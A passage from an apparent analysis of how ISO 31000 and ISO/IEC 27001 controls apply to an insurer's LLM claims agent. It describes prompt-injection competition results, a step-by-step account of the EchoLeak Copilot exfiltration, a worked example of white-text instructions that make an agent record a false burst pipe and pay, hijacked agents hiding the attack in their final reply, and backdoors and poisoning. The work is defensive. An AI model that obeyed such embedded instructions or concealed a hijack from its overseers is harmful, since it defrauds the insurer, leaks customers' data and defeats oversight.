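CAISI also repeated attacks on five malicious tasks 25 times each. The average success rate rose from 57% on one attempt to 80% over 25. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, the result would have been almost 100%, so some tasks must have been easy to trigger while others stayed difficult even after 25 tries. The tasks also differed in how much damage they would do, from sending a harmless email to stealing and deleting a user's files. CAISI recommends looking at each task separately, which fits well with clause 6.1.2 because it requires an assessment of the likelihood and consequences of each risk.

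Newer models resist these attacks much better. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) analysed a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models. All 13 were hijacked at least once, but the success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% to 8.5%. The attackers could see the conversation before the injection point and knew which action to aim for, so Dziemian and colleagues describe the results as an upper bound on vulnerability to single-turn attacks, not an estimate of how often attacks happen. An insurer could still use the 17-fold difference between models when choosing a model. CAISI reports in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that attacks developed against the more robust models were especially likely to work on weaker ones, but not the other way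 round.

In most of the competition's scenarios, an attack counted as a success only if the agent's final reply also concealed it. The 8,648 successes show that such concealment is possible, which makes the laptop method unreliable for agents even after a year of use. People can see that a stolen laptop is missing, but an agent that a fraudster has tricked into paying €480 may report that it handled the claim normally.

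Later tests also confirm that repeated attempts matter, although less than the simple formula predicts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from the security firm Gray Swan for an older model. According to Anthropic, Gray Swan chose attacks that had worked on several models. Anthropic's report on Opus 5 covers a coding test with 40 scenarios and 200 attempts at each, without extra safeguards. The last column below shows the results expected if attempts were independent and had equal chances of success.

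| Test | Success on one attempt | Success after repeated attempts | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, five tasks | 57% | 80% after 25 | Almost 100% |
| The Decoder, Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Anthropic, Opus 5 in coding | 0.56% | 13 of 40 scenarios (33%) after 200 | 27 of 40 (67%) |

The likely reason is that successes cluster in a few weak spots. Suppose an attack succeeds 1% of the time on average. It might work once in 100 tries on every type of claim, or every time on one type in 100. In the second case, a fraudster gains nothing by repeating the attack on the other types, but once they find the weak one, the attack always works. Attackers can also learn from each failure, in which case the formula underestimates their chance of success. But as Anthropic points out, repeated attempts also increase the chance of detection.

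A test result from one setting may be a poor guide to the risk in another. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, withstood all 200 attacks in a restricted coding environment. When it operated software through a graphical screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. An insurer that tests its agent only on plain text and then lets it click through the claims software can't reuse the earlier risk rating.

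### Which changes trigger a new assessment?

Under clause 8.2 of ISO/IEC 27001, the organisation decides what makes a change significant. Whether the insurer has to reassess its agent depends a good deal on where the change comes from.

Provider updates are the most visible source of change. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026). Version 5.1 followed on 1 September and version 5.2 in November. An insurer that reassesses its risks only every January would have missed three models in about five months. If it decides to switch models, it is proposing a change, and that change would be hard to call insignificant because the model makes the decisions. If the provider replaces the model under the same product name, the change "occurs" in the clause's sense and the requirement applies, even if nobody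 tells the insurer. The insurer can't act on a change it doesn't know about, so it should get the provider to promise notice or to let it stay on a fixed version.

A provider may make a smaller change than releasing a new model, such as adjusting its safety filters. When Fable 5's filters flagged a request about a subject such as hacking or biology, another model answered it and the user was told. In early testing, the filters in version 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than those in 5.1. Few emails about burst pipes would trigger such filters, so this insurer could reasonably call the change insignificant, though a company that handles claims from laboratories might not.

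New information can also change a rating. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for version 5.1 raises the company's rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from the model's own misaligned behaviour from very low to low. Anthropic attributes the change to greater uncertainty after disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity tests. Clause 8.2 doesn't restrict "changes" to the organisation's own systems, so the insurer could treat such an announcement, or a new kind of attack, as a trigger for a new risk assessment. New attacks appear often. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), organisers have rerun the hijacking competition several times, most recently in June, July and August 2026.

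Retraining is simpler to handle if the insurer does it. If it trains its own copy of a model further on last year's claims, someone has to propose, pay for and schedule the work, so clause 8.2 applies before the new version goes live. Deciding how much to test again is harder. When engineers replace one part of a conventional program, they can often concentrate on testing that part and whatever depends on it. But training a model on burst-pipe claims may also change how it treats flood claims, and nobody can reliably tell whether it has by examining the changed numbers inside the model. The 300 clean runs from before the training are weak evidence about the new version, so the insurer should repeat the whole test.

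The clause is least suited to changes that come from stored memory and new context. For example, an employee might overrule the agent and accept a late invoice after a storm. The agent might then store a note that late invoices are acceptable after storms and apply it to 400 claims over the winter. Nobody proposed a change, and a single note would hardly count as significant. After a year, the agent may have thousands of notes and behave quite differently from the one the insurer tested. The clause has no rule for adding up small changes, so unless the insurer makes one, the agent won't be reassessed until the next planned assessment.

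An agent's behaviour can also worsen while its model and memory stay the same. *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (Huwyler, 2025) lists several forms of this drift, including changes in incoming data, changes in user behaviour, and feedback loops. For example, if customers started using chatbots to write their claims, their emails would become longer and more polished, and might sway the agent more.

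The insurer can close much of this gap in its own procedures. It could define significant changes to include a new model version, a new tool, a certain number of stored notes, or a rise in the share of decisions that staff overturn. It could also run the same set of tests every week and reassess the risks when the results change. Clause 8.2 allows all of this but does not specifically require any of it.

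### Is it enough to leave the method open?

ISO 31000 describes risk management as dynamic and its process as iterative, which fits what an AI agent needs. Filling in a form once a year would be a poor way to apply it. Neither standard prescribes a technique, so the insurer is free to run 30,000 tests, vary the wording and hire people to attack the agent. If ISO had prescribed a technique for AI in 2018, it would almost certainly be obsolete now. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) points to a separate standard, IEC 31010, for help choosing a technique.

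This is a good defence of the standards' flexibility, but the same flexibility allows an insurer to try five emails and write "unlikely". ISO 31000 accepts likelihoods that are subjective and expressed in words, and since it is only guidance, nobody checks. ISO/IEC 27001 is stricter. An auditor could ask whether a second assessor would get a comparable result from five other emails, and the insurer would have no good answer. But the auditor would have to understand the problem well enough to ask, because the standard doesn't specify a number of tests or a margin of error.

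AI-specific rules have not fully solved this. Huwyler finds the same omission in the EU AI Act, the US government's voluntary framework for AI risk and ISO's management standard for AI, which all call for risk assessment but leave the method to the organisation.

### Probabilistic risk assessment and its limits

Engineers of nuclear plants and spacecraft have long had to rate failures too rare to count. They use probabilistic risk assessment, which breaks an accident into a sequence of events and estimates the probability of each. If a valve fails once in 1,000 uses and its backup once in 100, both fail together once in 100,000 uses, again assuming the failures are independent.

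Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, explain that this can't simply be copied because developers can't divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates. New releases, further training or the system's own actions can also create new ways to fail, so the system has what they call a "time-varying failure surface" rather than a fixed probability of failure.

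In their adaptation, the assessor starts with aspects of the system, such as its capabilities, knowledge and access, and considers what hazards each could create. For the insurer, one aspect would be the agent's power to order payments. The assessor then traces the path from that aspect to the harm: a fraudster hides an instruction in an email, the agent stores a false note, the payment goes out, and nobody notices until the end of the quarter. Finally, the assessor places the likelihood and severity in broad bands, for example a factor of ten wide, and records the evidence and assumptions behind each estimate. A workbook combines the estimates into a report card.

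The second step would help the insurer most because it covers what happens after the model makes a mistake. It also fits ISO 31000, which advises organisations to consider sequences of risks. The numerical estimates are less convincing. At 10,000 emails a day, a band from 0.01% to 0.1% means one to ten failures a day, and the insurer's limit could easily fall within that range. Where failure data are missing, the estimate rests on the assessor's judgement. Writing down the assumptions makes that judgement easier to challenge but doesn't make it accurate. Wisakanto and colleagues accept that no current method can give complete guarantees, and they designed theirs mainly for harms to society from general-purpose AI, not for an insurer's claims department.

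Huwyler proposes simulating many combinations of frequency and cost to estimate possible financial losses, but missing data are the main obstacle here too. Vulnerability databases record software flaws, but not how often models invent facts or treat people unfairly. Huwyler was able to sort each of 133 reported AI incidents from 2025 into one of nine threat categories. This suggests that the categories are broad enough, but it doesn't test whether the simulated losses would be accurate. Drift hardly appeared among the incidents, probably because companies seldom publicise it.

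In *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models*, Raza, Radwan and colleagues (2026) focus on the quality of the tests. They want every score to have a confidence interval, and they want evaluators to record the model version and settings so that others can repeat the test. Both practices would help the insurer show that its results are comparable. The framework also includes vetoes, so that a good average can't hide a critical failure. An agent that takes unsafe actions in 20% or more of cases automatically gets the lowest safety score. That threshold seems far too high for an agent that makes payments. Raza and colleagues say the framework still needs to be tested in real deployments.

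Ziosi and colleagues go through the stages of ISO 31000 and collect the problems that remain for the most capable general-purpose models. They deliberately offer no solutions, but they separate problems on which experts lack a consensus from those where organisations fail to apply existing knowledge. By that distinction, a test with five emails is a failure of application, which the insurer could correct within days. How to rate an agent that has been collecting its own notes for a year looks more like a problem without an agreed answer.

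## Which ISO/IEC 27001 controls protect a language model and its data?

Annex A protects the files and computers around a language model fairly well. It does less about what the model has learned and the text it processes, because most of the controls are designed for software that follows its code and for secrets stored in files.

The insurer's model is easiest to examine in its first year, when it only drafts letters and an employee sends them. An agent raises further problems because it can use its access rights without asking anyone. Suppose the insurer takes a ready-made model from a supplier instead of renting one, trains it further on 200,000 claims letters and runs it on its own servers. Independent brokers can also ask it questions through a web page.

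| Threat | How it happens | Annex A controls that help | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model theft | An intruder copies the weights file, or a broker collects enough answers to train an imitation | Access restriction (A.8.3) and encryption (A.8.24) for the file, monitoring (A.8.16) for the questions | The broker has permission to ask every one of the questions |
| Leaked training data or prompts | The model repeats a passage it memorised, or its standing instructions | Masking (A.8.11) before training, data leakage prevention (A.8.12) on the output | Access rights apply to the original letters, not to what the model learned from them |
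| Data poisoning | Someone plants false letters in the training data | Access restriction, logging (A.8.15), supplier controls (A.5.19 to A.5.22) | Letters that were already false when they arrived |
| Prompt injection | The model follows an instruction hidden in a customer's email | Access restriction, secure architecture (A.8.27), security testing (A.8.29) | The model still can't reliably tell instructions from material to read |
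| Compromised model supplier | An intruder builds hidden behaviour into the model before the insurer downloads it | Supplier controls (A.5.19 to A.5.23), security testing | Nobody can rule out hidden behaviour by inspecting the weights |
| Staff pasting secrets into public chatbots | An employee wants a summary of a medical report, and sends it to an outside company to get one | Acceptable use (A.5.10), training (A.6.3), data leakage prevention | Personal phones, and text that has already gone out |
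| False output | The model produces likely text, which may be untrue | Application requirements (A.8.26) and security testing, if the insurer counts correctness as a security requirement | No control tells the insurer to count it |

The table isn't complete. Kato and colleagues cite a survey that identifies 11 major types of attack on AI systems, and two of the threats above, careless staff and false output, involve no attacker.

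The existing controls probably work best against staff pasting secrets into chatbots. This leak is much like emailing a file to a private account, and the same rules, training and blocking software reduce it. Giving employees an approved chatbot also helps, because they have less reason to use another one.

### Copying a model by asking it questions

A thief who wants the insurer's model can try to steal the weights file. The controls in Annex A apply to this file much as they would to a customer database. The insurer gives only a few engineers access, encrypts the disk and logs every download. Disk encryption doesn't protect a running model, because the server normally has to decrypt the weights to use them, so the insurer has to guard the server as well.

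Encryption may also become less dependable. CBS News' *British spy chief warns of AI risks, calls for global agreement* reports that around the start of December 2026, the US National Security Agency called discoveries by frontier AI companies, along with possible advances in quantum computing, a "significant threat" to systems that protect key information.

A rival could get much of the model's value without access to the file. It could register as a broker, ask 50,000 questions about what policies cover, and train another model on the questions and answers. The imitation would have different weights and would probably be worse at questions unlike the ones the rival asked, but it may be good enough that the rival doesn't need to collect 200,000 letters. No access rule would stop this, since the insurer built the web page to answer brokers' questions.

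The insurer can slow the rival down by limiting how many questions each account may ask. At 200 a day, asking 50,000 questions takes 250 days from one account, but only five days from 50 accounts. Monitoring for anomalous behaviour (A.8.16) could include a search for groups of accounts that ask unusually many questions or cover an unusually wide range of subjects. The control allows this search but doesn't mention it, and an insurer that thinks of theft as copying files may monitor only downloads.

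Training data can leak through the same web page, because models sometimes memorise passages and repeat them. If one of the 200,000 letters describes a customer's surgery, a broker who asks about similar cases might receive part of that letter. In the claims database, access restriction would prevent this, because the software checks whether each user may open each record. The model has no separate records to check, because training has spread the influence of the letters over a huge set of numbers, and the same set produces the answers for every user.

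For the same reason, deleting the letter from the database (A.8.10) doesn't delete it from the model. The insurer has a better chance of keeping names and medical details out of the model if it removes them from the letters before training. It is safest to assume that users will eventually see the standing instructions in the prompt, and to keep passwords out of them.

### Why secure coding doesn't stop prompt injection

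Many security specialists compare prompt injection with an older attack, SQL injection. SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. If the insurer's website asks for a policy number and inserts the customer's input directly into a database command, an attacker can type SQL instead of a number, and the database will run it.

Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries. They give the database a fixed command with a placeholder and send the customer's text separately, so the database treats that text as a value whatever it contains. The secure coding control (A.8.28) handles this well because programmers can follow the rule to use such queries and reviewers can check it.

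David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), says in the NCSC's December 2025 article *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that comparing prompt injection to SQL injection is dangerous. A database handles commands and data differently, so programmers can enforce the separation, but an LLM receives both as one stream of text, with no separation to enforce.

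Developers can make the attack harder by marking the customer's email as data, training the model to give priority to the insurer's instructions, or trying to detect suspicious emails. These measures reduce the attack's success rate but can't guarantee that it will fail, because the underlying technology doesn't distinguish data from instructions. Even against the most resistant model in the 2026 hijacking competition, 0.5% of attacks succeeded. David C is especially wary of filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways.

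The article suggests thinking of an LLM as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into using its privileges for them. Programmers can usually fix this flaw in an ordinary program, but with an LLM they have to assume the trick will sometimes work and limit what the attacker gains from it.

Under a simple rule that David C takes from an online discussion between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, a model reading someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. While drafting a reply to a customer, the insurer's model could then open only that customer's file. A successful injection could still produce an odd letter, but it couldn't copy another customer's medical details from the database. This would be a strong safeguard, and it fits under access restriction (A.8.3). But the insurer could also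 give the model one account that can open every file, write a policy that permits this, and say that it has implemented A.8.3, because the control requires access to follow the insurer's own policy, which may be a poor one for an LLM.

Logging and monitoring also help. Attackers usually need several tries to refine an injection, so a record of the model's full inputs and outputs may reveal the early failures. The log would then contain customers' emails and draft letters, and the insurer would have to protect it as carefully as the claims files.

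If the insurer can't tolerate the remaining risk, the task may not be a good use for an LLM, according to David C. ISO 31000 also includes the option of avoiding the activity. David C argues that nobody can eliminate this risk in an LLM, but writes more cautiously in the article's summary that there is "a good chance" prompt injection will never have a remedy like the one for SQL injection. SQL injection also took a long time to bring under control. Researchers described it in the 1990s, attacks peaked around 2010, and it became rare on websites after a decade of breaches had led to better defaults. But developers who wanted to prevent it could use parameterised queries, and prompt injection has no equivalent yet.

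### A weakness without a patch

The control on technical vulnerabilities (A.8.8) requires an organisation to find out about weaknesses in its systems, evaluate its exposure and take "appropriate measures". This is routine for a web server. The vendor announces a flaw with a reference number and releases a patch, and the organisation installs it.

A weakness in a trained model may have no faulty line of code to correct. The developer can train the model further, but this may change other behaviour and doesn't always remove the weakness. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes NeuroStrike, an attack that targets individual neurons in a model and still works after the developer has trained the model with human feedback to behave well.

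Chu also covers research on backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that someone has trained into a model and that appear only in response to a trigger, such as an unusual phrase. If the ready-made model has one, the insurer could run 300 or even 30,000 test emails and see nothing wrong because none contains the trigger. Scanning incoming emails for known attacks wouldn't find it either. Chu offers a more general proof that a control at one layer of an AI system can't detect an attack confined to another layer. Real attacks often cross layers, so this limit doesn't always apply, but one good filter still isn't enough.

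Published defences are also uneven. Chu sorted 116 papers on agent security into 28 categories, based on the layer under attack and how quickly the attack takes effect. Seven categories had no published defence, and three of those contained documented attacks. Chu did the sorting alone. The survey also left out industry talks and vendors' notices, so companies may have defences that it missed.

None of this puts the insurer in breach of A.8.8. "Appropriate measures" need not mean a patch, and the insurer could stop using the model for claims that involve medical records until it has a replacement. But when a security team works through a weekly list of numbered flaws and patches, that list is unlikely to include such a decision.

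### EchoLeak

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant that answers questions using a person's work emails and documents. An attacker could steal private data by sending the person one email, even if they didn't click on anything. The security firm Aim Labs reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025, and Willison (2025) noted on 11 June that the fix was out. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025) gives its severity as 9.3 out of 10 and reports no evidence that anyone had exploited it maliciously.

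*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs how the attack got past several defences. The attack had four main steps, and Annex A has relevant controls for each.

1. The email arrives with instructions for Copilot in its text. Protection against malware (A.8.7) finds nothing, because the email contains no program. Microsoft also had a filter made for prompt injection, which the email evaded.
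2. Copilot reads the email together with the person's private files. Ordinary access restriction (A.8.3) permits this, since the person may open both.
3. Copilot writes some of the private data into a web address. Data leakage prevention (A.8.12) is the relevant control, and Copilot did remove suspicious links, but it missed links in an alternative format.
4. The person's software automatically loads an image from that address, which sends the data out. Microsoft had limited such loading to approved addresses, a sensible measure under secure architecture (A.8.27). One of the approved addresses belonged to a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch content from elsewhere, and it passed the data on.

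Microsoft therefore had a measure in place at most of these steps. An auditor could have marked several of the 93 controls as implemented, and the attack would still have worked.

Stricter access restriction at the second step would probably have limited the damage most. Reddy and Gujral recommend access control based on provenance, so that what Copilot may do with a text depends on where the text came from. If an email from a stranger can never be in the same prompt as confidential files, instructions in the email can't make Copilot reveal those files. This restriction makes the assistant less useful, because people often want an answer that draws on both.

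Blocking the outgoing data at the fourth step would have been easier. Willison attributes EchoLeak to the combination of private data, untrusted text and a way to send data out, and had already seen similar attacks in a dozen products. Removing any one of the three prevents the theft. For example, the insurer could display the model's drafts as plain text without links or images, a restriction that the wording of an email can't override.

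Security testing (A.8.29) might have found the whole chain before an outsider did, if the testers had attacked Copilot as a whole system. Reddy and Gujral call for continuous testing of this kind, since testing each filter separately could easily have missed how the gaps combined.

Vulnerability management worked fairly well here. The EchoLeak flaw was registered as CVE-2025-32711, and Microsoft fixed it without customers having to do anything. *EchoLeak* credits private disclosure and patching before publication with preventing harm. The links, the image loading and the list of approved addresses were ordinary software, which a company can correct. Copilot's customers couldn't evaluate their exposure to a flaw nobody had told them about, so for up to five months they depended on Microsoft to protect them, as customers of any cloud service depend on its provider.

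### Where did the training data come from?

Suppose the insurer's 200,000 training letters include 1,000 that it bought from a data supplier. In March, an employee removes duplicates and runs a program that converts deadlines from weeks to days. In September, staff notice that the model often gives storm victims 60 days instead of 30 to send their invoices. The wrong number could come from outdated policy terms, the conversion program, or bought letters that someone had poisoned.

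To find out, the insurer needs to know where each letter came from and what has happened to it since. A record of this is called data provenance. No control in Annex A requires such a record, though several come close.

The asset inventory (A.5.9) must list information and its owners. The entry "claims letters for model training, owner: head of data" meets this requirement. It doesn't have to name the supplier or the conversion program, or record which version of the letters was used to train which version of the model.

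Classification (A.5.12) sorts information by how much protection it needs. The insurer might label all the letters "confidential" and decide that their integrity is important. This affects how it protects them from then on, but a letter that was false on arrival gets the same label and protection as a genuine one.

The supplier controls are more promising. They require the insurer to manage the security risks of suppliers' products (A.5.19), agree on security requirements with each supplier (A.5.20), manage risks further up the technology supply chain (A.5.21), track changes in suppliers' services (A.5.22), and have processes for using and leaving cloud services (A.5.23). The insurer could use A.5.20 to demand a full history of the 1,000 letters. But the insurer decides which requirements are relevant, and it may ask only that the supplier encrypt the letters in transit.

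ISO/IEC 27002 comes closest to covering provenance in its guidance on A.5.21, which suggests that organisations seek assurance that they can trace critical components to their origin. A security manager is more likely to apply this to chips and software libraries than to training data, though training data is arguably a critical component of a model. The guidance isn't a requirement, and the insurer would struggle to apply it to the ready-made model because the developer may refuse to reveal what it used for training.

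Test information (A.8.33) covers how an organisation selects, protects and manages data for testing, so it applies to the insurer's test emails but not to the 200,000 letters used for training. The guidance recommends logging any copying of live data into a test system. The insurer should also make sure that none of the test emails is in the training data, since a model can do well on an email it has memorised.

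Change management (A.8.32) applies to changes to "information processing facilities and information systems". Installing a new version of the model is clearly such a change. It is less clear whether the control covers editing a folder of letters before the model is trained on them, although that edit may affect the model's answers more than any later software update.

Other controls help only partly. A log (A.8.15) may show that an employee opened the folder on 3 March, but not that the program misread "two months". A digital fingerprint of each file can prove that nobody has changed the file since the insurer took the fingerprint, but it can't reveal errors that were already there.

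The omission made more sense for older systems. If a customer's address in a database is wrong, the insurer can correct that one entry, and it hardly matters who typed it. A letter in the training data may influence answers to thousands of other customers, and correcting the letter doesn't change the model until the insurer retrains it. Darapaneni and colleagues divide the life of information into seven states: collected, retrieved, transformed, inferred, generated, remembered and acted upon. Each state raises new questions about provenance and accuracy, and they argue that traditional data governance deals only with the first state.

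A provenance record would make poisoned letters much easier to find, though it wouldn't prevent poisoning. Suppose 40 of the 200,000 letters are poisoned and a checker would recognise any of them on sight. A random sample of 500 letters has a 1 − (1 − 500/200,000)^40, or about 10%, chance of including at least one. If the record shows which 1,000 letters came from the supplier, and all 40 are among them, a random sample of only 100 from that batch has an over 98% chance of including at least one. The record would also show which versions of the model the insurer had trained on the bad batch and needed to replace.

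Annex A does not include such a record, but the insurer can add one as its own control. ENISA has also found a gap in traceability, and ISO/IEC 27090 gives guidance on AI threats such as poisoning.

### When the attacker uses AI

The case for conventional controls is much stronger when AI is the attacker's tool and the target is an ordinary computer system. The NCSC has argued this for some time, most recently in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), a 24 November article about criminals who use AI agents to break into networks. The agents run on software such as Artex, originally built to test defences. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC found none of the weaknesses these attackers exploited were new, and that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. The NCSC concluded that "AI does not make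 established cyber security controls obsolete".

The NCSC's advice overlaps heavily with Annex A. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* lists eight recommendations, including asset management (A.5.9), thorough logging (A.8.15), prompt repair of vulnerabilities (A.8.8) and strong authentication (A.8.5). A few are more specific than anything in the annex, such as limiting how many requests each account can make and planting fake credentials that only an intruder would try to use.

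The NCSC's incident figures also support its argument. Among large organisations, 88% of incidents began in one of four ways: flaws in public-facing applications, phishing, misuse of valid accounts, or flaws in remote services. Annex A has controls for all four. The 88% figure comes from the agency's annual report for the year to August 2026, as described in ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*.

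This evidence may be biased, because the NCSC can only describe attacks that somebody noticed. The current tools are noisy and easy to detect, but Martin reports that the agency warns future tools may be stealthier.

The latest models are also better at breaking into networks that have no obvious weakness. The UK AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra on a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports that both models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The testers had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, and the NCSC's Peter Haigh cautioned that the result doesn't show a model could evade a capable security team. Haigh still considers the existing standards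 adequate, but he wants organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours rather than days, a deadline that ISO/IEC 27001 doesn't set.

The NCSC can be confident in established controls and still be pessimistic about prompt injection. A stolen password is the same problem whether a person or an AI agent uses it, and the insurer can solve it with stronger authentication. Stronger authentication also protects the model, because an intruder who can log in to the server can copy the weights file instead of asking the model 50,000 questions.

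## What is left uncovered when the model can act on its own?

Annex A's controls can limit the damage an AI agent does, but none of them checks whether the agent is using its permissions on behalf of the right person. A fraudster who gets the insurer's agent to pay a false claim doesn't need to steal a password, because the agent already has permission to pay.

Such agents are also useful outside insurance. Nannini and colleagues describe accounting agents that extract data from invoices, compare it with purchase orders and trigger payments. The table applies the controls test to the insurer's agent, which settles claims of up to €500 without an employee's approval.

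| Controls | What carries over | Assumption that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Identity (A.5.16) | The agent has its own account, a named owner and a retirement date | One account stands for one actor, whose conduct is fairly stable |
| Access rights (A.5.15, A.5.18, A.8.2, A.8.3) | The agent can open only certain files and pay only small sums | Whoever holds a permission can tell whose orders to follow |
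| Segregation of duties (A.5.3) | One party assesses a claim and another releases the money | Two checkers make different mistakes |
| Logging (A.8.15) | The insurer has a record of every file opened and every payment | The account in the log belongs to whoever wanted the action |
| Monitoring (A.8.16) | An alarm goes off at unusual sums, times or volumes | Misuse looks unusual |
| Incident response (A.5.24 to A.5.28) | Staff suspend the account and investigate | Staff can find the faulty part, remove it and reconstruct what happened |

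### How a false claim passes every check

Suppose a customer's basement floods, and the policy excludes floods but covers burst pipes.

1. The customer emails a claim for €480. White text at the bottom says that a supervisor has inspected the damage and that the agent should record a burst pipe.
2. The agent opens the email and the customer's file. It has permission to read both.
3. The model treats the white text as an instruction, and the agent writes "burst pipe" in the file. It has permission to write there.
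4. The agent orders the payment. The payment system checks that the agent's credentials are valid and that the amount is below €500, and both checks succeed.
5. The activity log shows that the agent opened a file, wrote a note and paid a claim, exactly as it would for a real burst pipe.

Every check worked as designed. The checks establish which account made the request and whether it has permission, but not who prompted the agent to make it. A reviewer could find the hidden sentence in a log of the model's full input, if the insurer keeps one.

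Fraudsters deceive human clerks too, so the weakness isn't entirely new. But an agent can mistake a sentence in a customer's letter for an order from a supervisor, which a clerk would rarely do, and a trick that works on one agent will probably work on every copy of it.

In the previous year, when the model only drafted letters, the insurer could follow David C's rule that a model reading someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. The rule is much harder to follow now. A customer can't order the insurer to pay, so under the rule an agent reading the customer's email couldn't pay either. It could only submit a claim, and ordinary software or an employee would have to decide whether to pay. That would be safer, but it would remove much of the reason for buying the agent.

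A less drastic option is to enforce the agent's limits in software outside the model, which Nannini and colleagues treat as one of the main cybersecurity challenges for agents. *Preparing an AI-Augmented SIEM for the EU Cyber Resilience Act* (Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2026) describes SEUXDR, a security monitoring product that works partly this way. A language model chooses how to respond to an attack on a customer's computers, but the computers run only commands on an approved list. This stops the model from running a destructive command it has invented, but it could still choose an approved command for a bad reason.

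Limits on single actions can also miss harm that comes from combining actions, which Chu considers a distinguishing feature of attacks on agents. The insurer's agent is allowed to open a medical report and to email a customer. If it emails the report to the wrong customer, it has used two permissions that it should have. Chu traces every attack on agents' tools in the survey to one cause, "principal trust inversion", which roughly means that the agent obeys a source with no right to instruct it.

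### Shared accounts and borrowed authority

The identity control (A.5.16) requires an organisation to manage identities from creation to removal. ISO/IEC 27002's guidance on this control includes "non-human entities", so it covers agents.

Software often logs in through a service account, which belongs to a program rather than a person. Suppose the insurer's website, its nightly reports and three agents all use the same one. The log would record that this account paid €480 at 10:42, but not which agent ordered the payment. If staff suspended the account, the website would also stop working. The guidance discourages shared identities without a good reason, so an insurer that follows it would give each agent its own account.

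The insurer still learns less from an agent's separate account than from an employee's. A new employee gets a new account, and the insurer decides what access to grant. But when the provider replaces the model behind the agent, the account and its permissions stay the same, even though the new model may handle claims differently.

Delegation makes it harder to tell whose authority an agent is using. For example, an employee authorized to settle only household claims asks an office assistant agent to clear the backlog after a storm. The assistant passes the job to the claims agent, which includes some car claims and sends the whole batch to a payment agent for payment. The payment system receives a valid request from the payment agent and can't detect that the employee who started the chain wasn't allowed to approve the car claims.

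The insurer could prevent this by attaching the employee's identity and permissions to every request along the chain and ensuring that no agent can expand those permissions. A.5.15 allows such a rule but doesn't suggest it. Without one, the agents' trust in each other is a weakness. Chu warns that a single compromised agent can spread malicious instructions through a whole group.

The controls on access rights are easier to apply. A.8.2 requires the insurer to restrict privileged access, which ISO/IEC 27002 describes as access that lets a person or process do what typical users can't. Paying claims without anyone's approval surely qualifies. The insurer should therefore review the agent's permissions more strictly than an ordinary clerk's, even if the IT department considers it just another application.

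### Two checkers and one email

Segregation of duties (A.5.3) means no one person controls every stage of a sensitive task. If one clerk assesses claims and another releases the money, a fraudster has to deceive or bribe both. The insurer's AI agent does both jobs, which defeats the purpose of the control.

A second agent helps less if it tends to fail in the same cases as the first. Suppose a hidden instruction in an email manipulates the first agent in 1% of attempts. If the second agent had an independent 1% chance of failing, both would fail in 0.01% of attempts. But if it runs on the same model and reads the same email, it may follow the same instruction. If it did so in half of the cases where the first agent failed, both would fail in 0.5% of attempts, 50 times as often. The insurer would have segregated the duties on paper in either case.

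The second checker should rely on information the claimant can't write. Software that compares the file with the policy terms wouldn't be enough, because it would find the words "burst pipe" that the first agent entered. A report from a plumber chosen by the insurer would be better, though it may cost too much for a claim of €480.

The insurer could also ask employees to approve every payment. If 2,000 of the day's 10,000 emails lead to a payment and each payment takes two minutes to check, the checks take about 67 hours a day, which is the work of nine full-time employees. One employee could do it at ten seconds per payment, but since nearly all of the payments are correct, this employee would probably get used to clicking "approve", a problem known as approval fatigue. The employee may also see only the agent's summary, which the fraudster's text has influenced.

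Human approval can fail even when very large sums are at stake. Shinde reports in *Binance heist puts focus on rising cyberattacks by nation-state actors* that Jayant Dave of the security company Check Point has tracked at least seven major cryptocurrency thefts since 2024 and found that people approved the malicious transaction in four of them. These cases don't show that the approvers were tired or that an AI agent was involved. An insurer would probably make better use of its approvers if it sent them only the doubtful payments, along with the original emails.

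### When misuse looks like ordinary work

The monitoring control (A.8.16) requires organisations to look for anomalous behaviour. Monitoring could catch an agent that pays 300 claims at three in the morning, but it would probably miss a single wrong payment of €480 for a burst pipe, because that looks like an ordinary claim.

Monitoring whole sequences of actions may work better. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long tasks that, during limited internal use, failed in ways the company's earlier tests hadn't caught. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures and added "trajectory-level monitoring" before restoring limited access. A similar monitor at the insurer could compare the agent's note with the email and flag the change from a flood to a burst pipe. But if the monitor is also a language model, the fraudster can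 try to deceive it too.

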